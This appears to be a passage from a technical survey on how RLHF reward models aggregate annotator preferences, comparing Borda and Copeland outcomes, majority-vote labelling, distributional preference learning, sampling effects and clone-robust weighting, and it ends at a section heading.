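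The proof assumes a continuum of voters, but annotation projects have a finite number of annotators. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by replacing continuity with a requirement that small changes in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) needs fewer assumptions. It shows that with four or more options, Borda is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition, treats all voters equally and all options equally, and is Pareto efficient, whether the number of voters is finite or infinite. This does not hold for three options, for which *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules that satisfy the modified condition and other sensible requirements but are far from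 Borda.

These theorems support Borda only if one accepts Maskin's weakening of independence. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken it differently. They prove that their version, Coherent IIA, together with five other axioms, singles out one method of deciding which candidates defeat which.

Maskin's reasoning about strength of preference also fits elections better than language models. A model may produce five near-copies of one answer, and an annotator who ranks all five between $x$ and $y$ reveals little more about how strongly they prefer one to the other than if there were only one copy. The argument works best when the compared responses differ in substance.

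Comparison data also restrict which other rules a developer could use. Suppose two annotators rank $b$, $a$, $c$ and $c$, $a$, $b$, while another two rank $a$, $b$, $c$ and $c$, $b$, $a$. Both groups split evenly on every pair, but $b$ and $c$ tie for the most first places in the first group, while $a$ and $c$ tie in the second. A method that uses only the share of annotators who prefer each option in a pair therefore cannot count first places. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position in each ranking, only Borda and rescaled versions of it can be computed from those shares. Copeland can also be computed from them, but it does not award points by position.

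### Changing the winner by ranking its rival last

When the ranking of a third option can change which of two others wins, annotators have a reason to lie about it. Among the five annotators, red has 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Blue's three supporters honestly rank blue first, red second and green third. If two of them claim to prefer green to red, red falls to 5 points, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6.

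Five annotators who each compare all three pairs provide 15 labels. Two false labels are enough to move blue ahead of red, even though neither involves blue, while one would only produce a tie. With green's reward set to zero, the two false labels change red's fitted reward from 1.55 to about 0.27 and blue's from 1.24 to about 0.54. Red's two supporters can't retaliate by ranking blue lower, because they already rank it last.

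If all three of blue's supporters do this, green finishes with 5 points and red with 4, even though all five annotators actually prefer red to green. This doesn't violate Pareto efficiency, which applies only to the preferences people report.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive makes RLHF vulnerable. They rely on an established fact about the Borda count, citing the philosopher Michael Dummett, and do not prove a new theorem or test annotators who behave strategically. Other voting rules have this problem too. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three options can win, any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings sometimes lets a voter benefit from a false ballot, unless one voter alone always decides the winner. Maskin argues that rules based on numerical ratings are more vulnerable, because voters can benefit from exaggerating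 even when there are only two options.

To profit from a false label, an annotator has to see the right pair and guess roughly how others will judge the rest. One person labelling random pairs would find this hard, though an organised group might manage it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting rules and other mechanisms that developers train from data, lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem. A later section covers whether the incentive to mislabel remains after the policy step.

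### Estimating a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked their theory in a setting simple enough to calculate by hand. Each response is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility is always $a$. At 0.8 or above, its utility is $2a$ or 0, depending on a hidden coin toss. The average utility is $a$ in both ranges, so the response with the highest average utility is 1.

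The Borda score is $a + 0.1$ below 0.8 and $a/2 + 0.05$ above it. It drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold and climbs back only to 0.55, so the response with the highest average utility scores the same as the one at $a = 0.45$. The rewards learned from simulated comparisons closely followed the Borda score, not the average utility. This confirms that ordinary training behaves as the theorem predicts when the theorem's conditions roughly hold, but it doesn't show how closely a language model trained on sparse data would follow that prediction.

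The paper's proposed remedy is *distributional preference learning*, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and predicts

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. In the other, categorical version, the model spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Training still uses ordinary comparison labels and chooses the distributions that make those labels most probable.

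Labels that record only which response won can still reveal a spread in a response's scores. In the simulation, a response at 0.9 beats every response below 0.8 exactly half the time, whether the opponent is at 0.1 or 0.7. If each response had a single score, the model would predict more wins against the weaker opponent. A large $\sigma$ reduces this predicted difference. If two means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts a 92% win rate for the higher-scoring response, but raising one standard deviation to 3 cuts this to 63%. The method assigned high variance to the responses above 0.8. However, it treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, while a real annotator judges both responses from the same point of view.

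For a whole dataset, the paper measures disagreement with

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}.$$

A value of 1 means the responses explain all the variation in scores, and lower values mean hidden context explains more of it. Since hidden context includes annotators' mistakes, a low value doesn't by itself show that people want different things.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels

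The larger experiment used Anthropic's mixed dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Most prompts in the helpfulness part were innocent requests, while most in the harmlessness part tried to provoke harmful behaviour. Reward models learned to judge each kind by its own standard, so the mixture initially caused little conflict. So that prompts would no longer reveal the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the original objective, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, which the paper says is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and annotators.

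They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The test set contained 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into producing harmful content. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate below is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with annotators on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

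| Method | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

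The standard model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response in about a quarter of cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues connect this to Borda aggregation, under which a very helpful response can score well despite being harmful. The result fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it, because most ways of combining the two sets of labels would produce a rate between 3.7% and 52.4%.

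The $r^2$ measure did detect the mixture. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the lower value for the combined data indicates more hidden context. But a value of 0.53 came from the mixture in the mean-and-variance version and from harmlessness labels alone in the categorical version. A developer can therefore use $r^2$ to compare datasets under one version of the method, but can't conclude much from a value on its own.

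The jailbreak rate fell only with *risk-averse* scoring, which replaces the average score with the 1st percentile of the distribution, roughly $\mu - 2.33\sigma$ for a normal curve. When responses were scored by the average, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. In the paper's example, a prompt asks for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful response has a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, because helpfulness labels raise its score and harmlessness labels lower it. The refusal therefore has the higher 1st percentile.

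The standard model failed on 47 pairs. Risk-averse scoring reduced that to 25 in the categorical version, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. In the mean-and-variance version, it reduced failures only to 38, a difference of nine pairs, which is too small to say much about. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot with them.

Risk-averse scoring is also a different voting rule. It nearly gives a veto to any sizeable group that dislikes a response, which is reasonable when that group is objecting to harm. On matters of taste, it would favor bland answers even more than Borda does. The mean-and-variance version has another problem. It uses a normal curve, which is symmetric, so a response that a minority loves can get the same wide spread as one that a minority hates. In the Pell Grant example, risk-averse scoring could make the chatbot more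 likely to leave out the grant. The paper also encourages developers to read the responses with the widest spreads themselves, which would give them a chance to notice such a case before release.

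## How majority-vote labels turn Borda into Copeland

The Borda result assumes that the labels preserve the split among annotators. If three people out of five prefer blue to red, blue wins three labels and loses two. Before fitting the reward model, many developers ask several annotators to judge the same pair and keep only the majority's label. Halpern and colleagues report that developers do this deliberately in many prominent deployments, discarding the size of the majority as noise. With these labels, the same Bradley–Terry loss produces a reward model that ranks responses by Copeland score.

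### Replacing vote shares with winners

The proof needs one change. Let $M(a \succ b)$ be 1 if a majority prefers $a$ to $b$, 0 if a majority prefers $b$, and $1/2$ for a tie, and put $M$ in the loss in place of the share $P$. If every pair carries equal weight and the loss has a finite minimum, the fitted rewards satisfy

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r^*(a) - r^*(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} M(a \succ b).$$

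The right-hand side is the Copeland score of $a$, with half a point for each tie, and the rest of the argument still holds.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove a more general version. They give each pair two weights, $m_{ab}$ for labels that favour $a$ and $m_{ba}$ for labels that favour $b$. If $m_{ab} + m_{ba}$ is the same for every pair, the rewards follow the order of the totals $\sum_b m_{ab}$. This is the Borda order if the weights count annotators, and the Copeland order if the majority's choice gets all of the pair's weight.

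Majority vote among the five annotators produces three labels: blue over red, blue over green, and red over green. The reward model therefore ranks blue first, red second and green third.

With these labels, no finite rewards minimise the loss. If blue, red and green have rewards $2t$, $t$ and 0, the loss is about 0.75 at $t = 1$ and 0.10 at $t = 3$, and it keeps falling towards zero as $t$ grows. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that this happens for any single pair whose label always goes the same way. In practice, weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and stopping training early keep the rewards finite.

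The earlier penalty on large rewards does the same. With its weight $\lambda$ at 0.1, the fitted rewards are 1.76 for blue, 0 for red and −1.76 for green. Blue's lead over red rises to 3.39 when $\lambda$ is 0.01 and to 5.25 when it is 0.001. The order never changes, but the size of the gap depends on a training setting instead of on the annotators.

So merging matters even when there are only two responses. In the Pell Grant example, the 80–20 split gave a reward gap of 1.39. After a majority vote, the gap has no upper limit, and a 51–49 split would give the same labels. The policy step depends on reward gaps, so this can change the trained model even if the ranking stays the same.

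Whether that is a good trade depends on why people disagree. If five annotators share a standard and each independently applies it correctly 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, so the vote removes some noise. But if three of them want one thing and two want another, the majority label discards the preference of the two.

### Xiao and colleagues' one-label assumption

Xiao and colleagues want to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda violates so many voting axioms. They start by assuming that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses. Different people may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. They consider one label per pair realistic because a second would double the cost of annotation. They also quote OpenAI's account of training InstructGPT, in which each labeller ranked between four and nine responses, or 6 to 36 pairs.

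When each pair has only one label, each response's share of that pair's labels is either 0 or 1, so the data already have the same form as majority-vote results. Xiao and colleagues conclude that ordinary Bradley–Terry training then satisfies both pairwise-majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

Two other axioms, Pareto efficiency and majority consistency, fail under the assumption. Pareto efficiency fails if the labels put red over green, green over blue and blue over red, because all three rewards come out equal even though every recorded label comparing red with green favours red. Majority consistency requires that a response ranked first by more than half the annotators come first. Xiao and colleagues do not see the failure of majority consistency as a serious limitation, since an annotator with cyclic preferences has no clear first choice.

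For projects with several annotators per pair, they recommend taking the majority vote before fitting, and call the result *Copeland RLHF*. They prove that it satisfies all four axioms if every annotator has a complete ranking and no pair is tied. Their proof of Pareto efficiency shows only that a response that every annotator ranks below another cannot finish above it. In fact it must finish below, because the preferred response beats everything the rejected one beats, as well as the rejected one itself, and so has at least one more win. The result requires a reward model that can score each response independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that with linear rewards, the same loss still satisfies pairwise-majority consistency but not Pareto efficiency.

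The proof of Condorcet consistency has a gap. It sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which assumes that the loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards. A Condorcet winner never loses a majority label, so by Ford's condition there is no such minimum when a Condorcet winner exists. The proof therefore fails in every case the axiom covers, but its conclusion still holds. With a penalty on large rewards, the loss does reach its minimum at finite rewards, and those rewards follow the Copeland order. Without the penalty, the loss can approach its lower limit only if the winner's reward exceeds every other reward by a margin that grows without bound.

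### One label from a divided group

The more serious problem is that Xiao and colleagues define a majority by the labels in the dataset, so when a pair has only one label, one person's choice counts as the majority.

Suppose the developers independently pick one of the five annotators at random for each pair of colours. Red always gets the label over green. The other two labels depend on who is picked, so four datasets are possible.

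| Red–blue label | Green–blue label | Probability | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | 0.36 | Blue, red, green |
| Red | Blue | 0.24 | Red, blue, green |
| Red | Green | 0.16 | Red, green, blue |
| Blue | Green | 0.24 | Three-way tie (cycle) |

The theorem holds for each of these datasets, but blue, the group's actual Condorcet winner, wins both its contests with probability only 0.36, compared with 0.40 for red. On average, red wins 1.4 labels, blue 1.2 and green 0.4, which are their Borda points divided by five.

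The mismatch grows with the number of responses. If a response has 60% support against each of eight others, and a different random annotator labels each pair, it wins all eight labels only 1.7% of the time.

For InstructGPT, by contrast, one person ranked all the responses to a prompt, so the fit follows one randomly chosen ballot, which never contains a cycle if the annotator is consistent. Blue comes first with probability 0.6 and red with probability 0.4, but red still has more expected wins, 1.4 to blue's 1.2.

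The statisticians Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed what happens when one simply counts wins in random comparisons. They call this the Copeland counting algorithm, which is confusing here, because the order it recovers is that of the average probability of winning, in other words the Borda score. For $n$ responses with $r$ labels per pair, they guarantee that the method finds the top response with probability at least $1 - 1/n^{14}$ if its score leads the next by at least

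$$8\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n r}}.$$

With nine responses and one label per pair, the required lead is almost 4, but no score can exceed 1, so the guarantee never applies. For it to cover a lead of 0.1, each pair would need about 1,560 labels. The bound is conservative and fewer labels may well be enough, but one label per pair on one prompt is clearly a small sample.

A reward model avoids this by learning from many prompts together. Suppose thousands of prompts are so similar that the model gives their red-type, green-type and blue-type responses the same three rewards. The model then fits all their labels at once, the shares approach those of the whole population, and red ranks first, as Borda requires. Single labels thus produce a lottery without pooling across prompts and Borda with full pooling. A real network is somewhere in between, and neither extreme reliably ranks the population's Condorcet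 winner first.

Small panels have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a large population has the same 60–40 division, and three random people vote on each pair. Their majority favours blue over red 64.8% of the time, and blue over green equally often. Across many such labels, red averages 1.35 wins and blue 1.30, so the model still ranks red first, even though every label is a majority vote. With panels of five, blue wins each vote 68.3% of the time and moves ahead, by 1.37 to 1.32. In this example, the model ranks blue first, as the population's majorities do, only if panels pick blue more than two-thirds of the time.

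The claim that collecting one label per pair restores majority consistency therefore holds for the recorded labels but not for the people who supplied them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) repeats the claim without this distinction. Xiao and colleagues describe the consistency as "largely incidental" and expect it to disappear once developers collect several labels per pair. A simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that annotators often agree. When they do, one person's label usually matches the majority's, and Borda and Copeland rarely differ on which response is best.

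### Matching proportions

Xiao and colleagues also argue that choosing a winner may be the wrong goal for a language model, which can give different responses on different occasions. They propose three axioms for response probabilities, which they take to be proportional to $e^{r}$. They prove results about these axioms but run no experiments.

Under the *preference matching* axiom, if 60% of annotators prefer one of two responses, the model should produce it 60% of the time. With more than two responses, the axiom applies only if one set of probabilities matches the split on every pair, which happens exactly when a Bradley–Terry model fits all the splits. Ordinary training then finds those probabilities, so it satisfies the axiom.

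*Preference equivalence* requires equal probabilities for responses in symmetrical positions, such as the three in a majority cycle. The formal definition is too broad. It counts two responses as equivalent if, after their names are swapped on the ballots, a further renaming can restore the original ballots. Swapping the names back always does this, so any two responses count as equivalent. The intended requirement seems to be that the renaming itself leaves the collection of ballots unchanged. Ordinary training satisfies that version.

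*Group preference matching* is the most demanding axiom. It divides annotators into subgroups that a Bradley–Terry model can represent, finds the matching probabilities for each subgroup, and averages them in proportion to subgroup size. If each annotator forms a subgroup, the result is each response's share of first places: 60% for blue, 40% for red and none for green. An ordinary fit to the five annotators' full labels fails the axiom because it gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%.

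The answer can depend on how one forms the subgroups, although Xiao and colleagues state that it doesn't. If one annotator ranks red, green, blue and another ranks blue, green, red, then as a single group they split evenly on every pair, so each colour gets one third. As two separate groups, they give red and blue one half each and green nothing. Xiao and colleagues' proof assumes that a subgroup's matching probabilities equal the average of its members', which is false here. Using first-place shares as the definition would avoid the ambiguity, but developers can't calculate those from pairwise shares alone.

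### How developers merge labels

Xiao and colleagues say each comparison usually has at most one labeller, while Halpern and colleagues describe majority votes as common. Both accounts may be right, but about different projects.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five people judging each pair. Annotators gave scores from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. To merge the labels for each pair, the researchers kept the three scores that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than 2. They averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. Pairs that rounded to zero stayed in the published dataset, but the researchers did not train reward models on them.

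These rules filter out more disagreement than a plain majority vote would. Two scores on opposite sides can both survive only if they are −1 and 1, and any mix of three such scores rounds to zero. So every pair used for reward-model training has three retained annotators who chose the same response. If five annotators split three to two and the three gave identical scores, the procedure would drop the other two and record the result as if it were unanimous. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among annotators, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect), but they attribute it partly to this filtering. They explain that large disagreement suggests a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something.

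The Copeland result requires every pair to carry equal weight, so it can also fail when developers drop close calls. Suppose response A beats B and ties with C, D and E, while B beats C, D and E. B has a Copeland score of 3 and A has 2.5. If developers discard the ties, A's only remaining label is its win over B, and an unpenalised fit ranks A first. HelpSteer3-Preference has two responses per prompt, so this could happen there only through pooling across prompts.

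Language models now supply some of the votes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own judgments, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. Taking the majority of six judgments raised its average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of preference judgments, from 87.0% to 89.6%. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, with their order shuffled to reduce position bias. The developers averaged the judgments and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000. Averaging reduces the model's inconsistency but adds no other points of view, since all four votes came from the same model.

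A single label can be enough when annotators largely agree. For a reward model that scores image edits, *EditScore* (2025) had two annotators discuss each item and agree on one ranking. These rankings matched the majority vote of all the annotators more than 97% of the time on average, so each item was labelled only once. In the colour example, by contrast, one annotator's choice between red and blue would match the majority of the five 60% of the time.

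## How the choice of responses to compare changes the result

Annotators can judge only the responses they see. A response's Borda score is an average over those responses, so whoever generates the responses helps decide which one wins, even if no annotator changes their mind.

### The mix of sampled responses

Take the five annotators again: two rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Suppose the developers draw both responses in each pair from a distribution $D$. A response that meets itself gets half a win, so

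$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Borda}(\text{red}) &= 0.5\,D(\text{red}) + 1.0\,D(\text{green}) + 0.4\,D(\text{blue}),\\
\mathrm{Borda}(\text{blue}) &= 0.6\,D(\text{red}) + 0.6\,D(\text{green}) + 0.5\,D(\text{blue}).
\end{aligned}$$

The three shares add up to 1, so red's lead over blue is $0.5\,D(\text{green}) - 0.1$. Red ranks first only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sample. Green can't win under any mix, but its share affects whether red or blue wins, because red beats green by five votes to none and blue beats green by only three to two. A developer who filters out poor responses before annotation could remove green and so make blue the winner.

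The sampled responses often come from the base policy. A response's Borda score is then the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from that policy. Halpern and colleagues point out that the policy step favours responses in order of this score.

Suppose the base policy produces red 30% of the time, green 40% and blue 30%. Measured by average win rate against the policy's responses, red leads blue by 0.67 to 0.57. If a round of training changes the shares to 50% red, 10% green and 40% blue, and the developers collect fresh comparisons from the updated model, blue leads by 0.56 to 0.51.

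These weights have some merit because they compare each response with what users would otherwise have received. But the frequencies come from the model's earlier training, and the five annotators had no influence on them.

### Comparing some pairs more often than others

The Borda theorem assumes that the developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. Real datasets can contain many comparisons of one pair and none of another. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of labels for the pair $a$ and $b$. At the minimum of the loss,

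$$\sum_b n_{ab}\,\sigma\big(r^*(a) - r^*(b)\big) = \sum_b n_{ab}\,P(a \succ b).$$

Each response's predicted wins still add up to its actual wins, but the responses no longer face the same mix of opponents. The ranking by reward may therefore differ from both the ranking by total wins and the ranking by average share of wins.

In the colour example, adding more labels that compare red with blue helps blue, because blue wins that comparison. Red and blue tie when their pair has exactly twice as many labels as each of the other two pairs, and blue leads when their pair has more than that.

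Uneven comparisons can also produce fitted rewards that contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose there are two more responses, orange and purple, and three new annotators. From best to worst, the first ranks them red, green, purple, orange; the second ranks them orange, red, green, purple; and the third ranks them purple, orange, red, green. All three prefer red to green. But if each annotator labels only green against purple, purple against orange, and orange against red, the first-named response wins each comparison by two to one. The fitted reward therefore rises by $\ln 2$ at each step from red to orange to purple to green. Green ends up about 2.08 above red, and the model predicts that 89% of annotators would prefer green to red.

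Everyone in this example has labelled the same pairs, and more labels for those pairs would not change the result. More labels would have fixed an earlier example, in which a unanimous preference was hidden because different people had labelled different pairs. With equal numbers of labels on all six pairs, red would beat green by six points to three. If the developers add labels only for red against green, red moves ahead once that pair has more than a third as many labels as each of the original three pairs. A later section covers deliberate choices about which pairs to label.

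Uneven comparisons also affect precision. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), the accuracy of estimated rewards depends on the connectivity and balance of the comparisons. Developers may still have good reasons not to choose pairs at random. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that a "Borda–Copeland" method gave stronger overall rankings than random pairs when annotation budgets were virtually unlimited. But a method that favours some pairs changes the weights in the loss, so developers can't assume the fitted rewards still follow the Borda order.

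### Axioms under unequal numbers of comparisons

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows which axioms hold for any numbers of comparisons when rewards are fitted by maximum likelihood with a broad family of link functions, including the logistic and the probit. One motivating case was kidney exchange, where researchers had asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, pooled the answers and fitted a single Bradley–Terry model.

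The middle column below gives the paper's results. The last column covers Bradley–Terry fits with the same number of labels for every pair, and its entries follow from the Borda theorem.

| Axiom | Any numbers of comparisons | Equal numbers, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency, defined on counts | Holds | Holds |
| Monotonicity | Holds | Holds |
| Pairwise-majority consistency | Fails | Fails |
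| Separability | Fails | Holds |

The paper's version of Pareto efficiency requires the fit to score $a$ at least as high as $b$ when $a$ beats $b$ more often than it loses to $b$ and, against every other response, has more wins and fewer losses than $b$. The fit satisfies this because, if $b$ had the higher reward, swapping the two rewards would make the data more probable, so the fit would not have been the best one. The three-annotator example does not contradict this result, because the axiom does not apply there. Red never faces purple, so it can't have more wins against purple than green has.

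Monotonicity means that an extra label for $a$ over $b$ never lowers $a$ or raises $b$ relative to any other response. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this their main result because of its conceptual importance. They say it gives annotators an incentive to take part, since a label can only move the rewards in the intended direction. Monotonicity also explains why the false labels discussed earlier work. An annotator who claims to prefer green to red lowers red relative to every response, including blue.

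The paper gives a counterexample to pairwise-majority consistency in which $a$ beats $b$ by 3 to 2, $a$ beats $c$ by 3 to 2, and $b$ beats $c$ by 10 to 1. The majorities rank $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ third, but $b$ gets the highest Bradley–Terry reward, at about 0.32, compared with 0 for $a$ and −1.26 for $c$. The first two pairs have 5 comparisons each and the third has 11. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, the results of the 2020 paper "strongly depend" on such differences in the number of comparisons.

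For Bradley–Terry, that overstates the role of unequal counts. If each pair in the counterexample had equal weight, $b$ would still lead, with win shares totalling 1.31 to 1.20 for $a$. Bradley–Terry also fails in the colour example, which has five labels on every pair. Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how often this failure occurs by drawing win shares uniformly from all the three-response cases in which the majorities rank $a$, $b$, $c$. Bradley–Terry violated the majority ranking in 16.6% of the draws. By the Borda theorem, the figure is exactly one sixth when every pair has the same number of comparisons.

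Unequal numbers of labels change which cases fail. Extra red–blue labels, as above, can remove a failure, but extra labels can also create one. Suppose $a$ beats both $b$ and $c$ by 60 to 40, and $b$ beats $c$ by 75 to 25. With equal numbers of labels, the fit follows the majorities. Once the pair $b$ and $c$ has more than twice as many labels as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks $b$ above $a$.

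Bradley–Terry can violate separability, but only when some pairs have more labels than others. Separability requires that if two datasets each rank $a$ above $c$, the merged dataset does too. In the paper's counterexample, both datasets contain ten comparisons of $a$ and $c$, of which $a$ wins six. In one dataset, $c$ also beats $b$ by 100 to 1, and in the other, $b$ beats $a$ by 100 to 1. Each dataset ranks $a$ above $c$ when fitted separately, but the merged data rank $c$ first and $a$ last. If every pair had equally many labels within each dataset, the rewards would follow total wins, and merging would add those totals, so $a$ would stay above $c$. Preference data merged from several projects rarely have that balance.

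Noothigattu and colleagues do not consider either failure pathological. In both counterexamples, the fit matches a lopsided result but reverses a narrow one to do so.

### Copies of a response

Near-identical responses, which voting theorists call clones, can also unbalance a dataset. Suppose the developers add an exact copy of blue to the comparison set. Annotators have no reason to prefer either version, so the five votes between them split evenly, 2.5 each. Each added copy therefore gives blue 2.5 more points but red only 2.

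| Copies of blue added | Red's points | Blue's points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 | 13.5 |

Three copies put blue ahead, although nobody's opinion has changed. With green's reward set at zero, red's fitted reward falls from 1.55 to about 0.70, and blue's falls from 1.24 to about 0.77. Blue leads because green is now one response in six, which is below the one-fifth threshold.

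Three copies of red would also have put blue ahead, by 15 points to 14.5. Copies of a response help whichever response does best against them, which isn't necessarily the one copied. Here, blue does better against red than red does against itself.

Language models often produce such copies. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model tends to concentrate its probability on a few kinds of answer, each of which it can phrase in many ways. The number of variants in a dataset then reflects the sampling and filtering process as much as anyone's preferences. Developers can detect and merge exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

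### A definition of clone robustness

The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced a requirement called independence of clones in 1987. Roughly, adding or removing clones must not change whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other candidate wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts this requirement to reward models. It represents each response as a point in a space of features, where points close together represent similar responses.

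Let $M$ be the set of compared responses and $r$ the reward function fitted to them. Add a response $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of some $x$ in $M$, and let $r'$ be the new fit. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every $M$ and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, some $\epsilon > 0$ guarantees that

$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(y) - r(y)| \le \delta \;\text{ for every } y \in M.$$

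The definition requires that the original and its near-copy get nearly the same reward and that no other reward change much. It assumes that both datasets contain the population's true preference shares, because with noisy data an extra response might add real information. This is a stricter requirement than Tideman's condition, which constrains only the winner.

Procaccia and colleagues use three types of annotator to show that the standard fit isn't robust. The first type, 40% of the population, tends to rank $a$, $b$, $c$. The second, 30%, tends to rank $c$, $a$, $b$, and the third, also 30%, tends to rank $b$, $c$, $a$. All three types make occasional mistakes according to a Bradley–Terry model. Each response's score below is the sum of its win shares, including half a win against itself.

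| Response | Score | Gain from a copy of $c$ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.59 | 0.45 | 2.04 |
| $b$ | 1.50 | 0.64 | 2.14 |
| $c$ | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.91 |

Adding the copy moves $b$ ahead of $a$. The fitted rewards follow these scores, so at least one of the two rewards must change by some fixed amount. This can happen however small $\epsilon$ is, because the copy is at distance zero from the original.

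Majority-vote labels don't solve the problem. In this example the majorities form a cycle, and each response starts with a Copeland score of 1. After the copy, $b$ has 2, $c$ has 1.5 and $a$ still has 1. (Maximal lotteries, which a later section covers, ignore exact copies, but near-copies can affect them.)

### Weighting responses by how distinct they are

Procaccia and colleagues propose to give less weight to responses in crowded regions. They choose a space $S$ meant to contain all possible responses, and imagine picking a point in it uniformly at random. The weight $w(a)$ is the probability that $a$ is the nearest response in the dataset, with ties split evenly. The new loss is

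$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{a,b} w(a)\,w(b)\,P(a \succ b)\,\log\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,r(a)^2.$$

In the paper's illustration, $S$ is a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset has responses at three of its corners, with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response, 0.1 away along one side, cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone. The other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24, and they would change less if the copy were closer to the original.

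The weights take the place of the sampling distribution $D$ in the earlier theorem. The rewards therefore rank responses by

$$\sum_b w(b)\,P(a \succ b),$$

which is still a Borda score, but against opponents spread evenly over the space $S$ instead of opponents in the proportions that someone happened to sample. If the responses already cover the space evenly, the new loss gives the same rewards as the old one, once the penalty is suitably scaled.

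The paper proves that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided that each annotator's rewards change with distance no faster than some fixed rate. The proof breaks the addition of a near-copy into three changes. First, the weights of other responses shift slightly. Next, the original splits its weight with an exact copy, which leaves every reward unchanged. Finally, the exact copy becomes a near-copy, which slightly alters the preference shares. Because of the penalty on large rewards, a small change in the loss moves the best rewards by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

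That constant depends on the responses already present. Halpern and colleagues restate the definition to require a single $\epsilon$ that works for every set of responses, which is a stronger condition than this proof establishes.

The condition on annotators is also easy to violate. Two medical answers that differ only in dose, 5 mg versus 50 mg, may be very close in a feature space built from their wording, though a doctor would judge them very differently. The method could then wrongly treat them as duplicates.

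Even when the condition holds, someone has to choose the space and the measure of distance, and Halpern and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only relative to that choice. In the colour example, if the points nearest to each colour fill a third of the space, red wins regardless of how many exact copies of blue the dataset contains. If the points nearest to green fill less than a fifth, blue wins. With the weighting, the result between red and blue depends on the geometry of the space instead of the number of copies, and the annotators have no more influence over the geometry than they had over the sampling.

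### An experiment with descriptions of Paris

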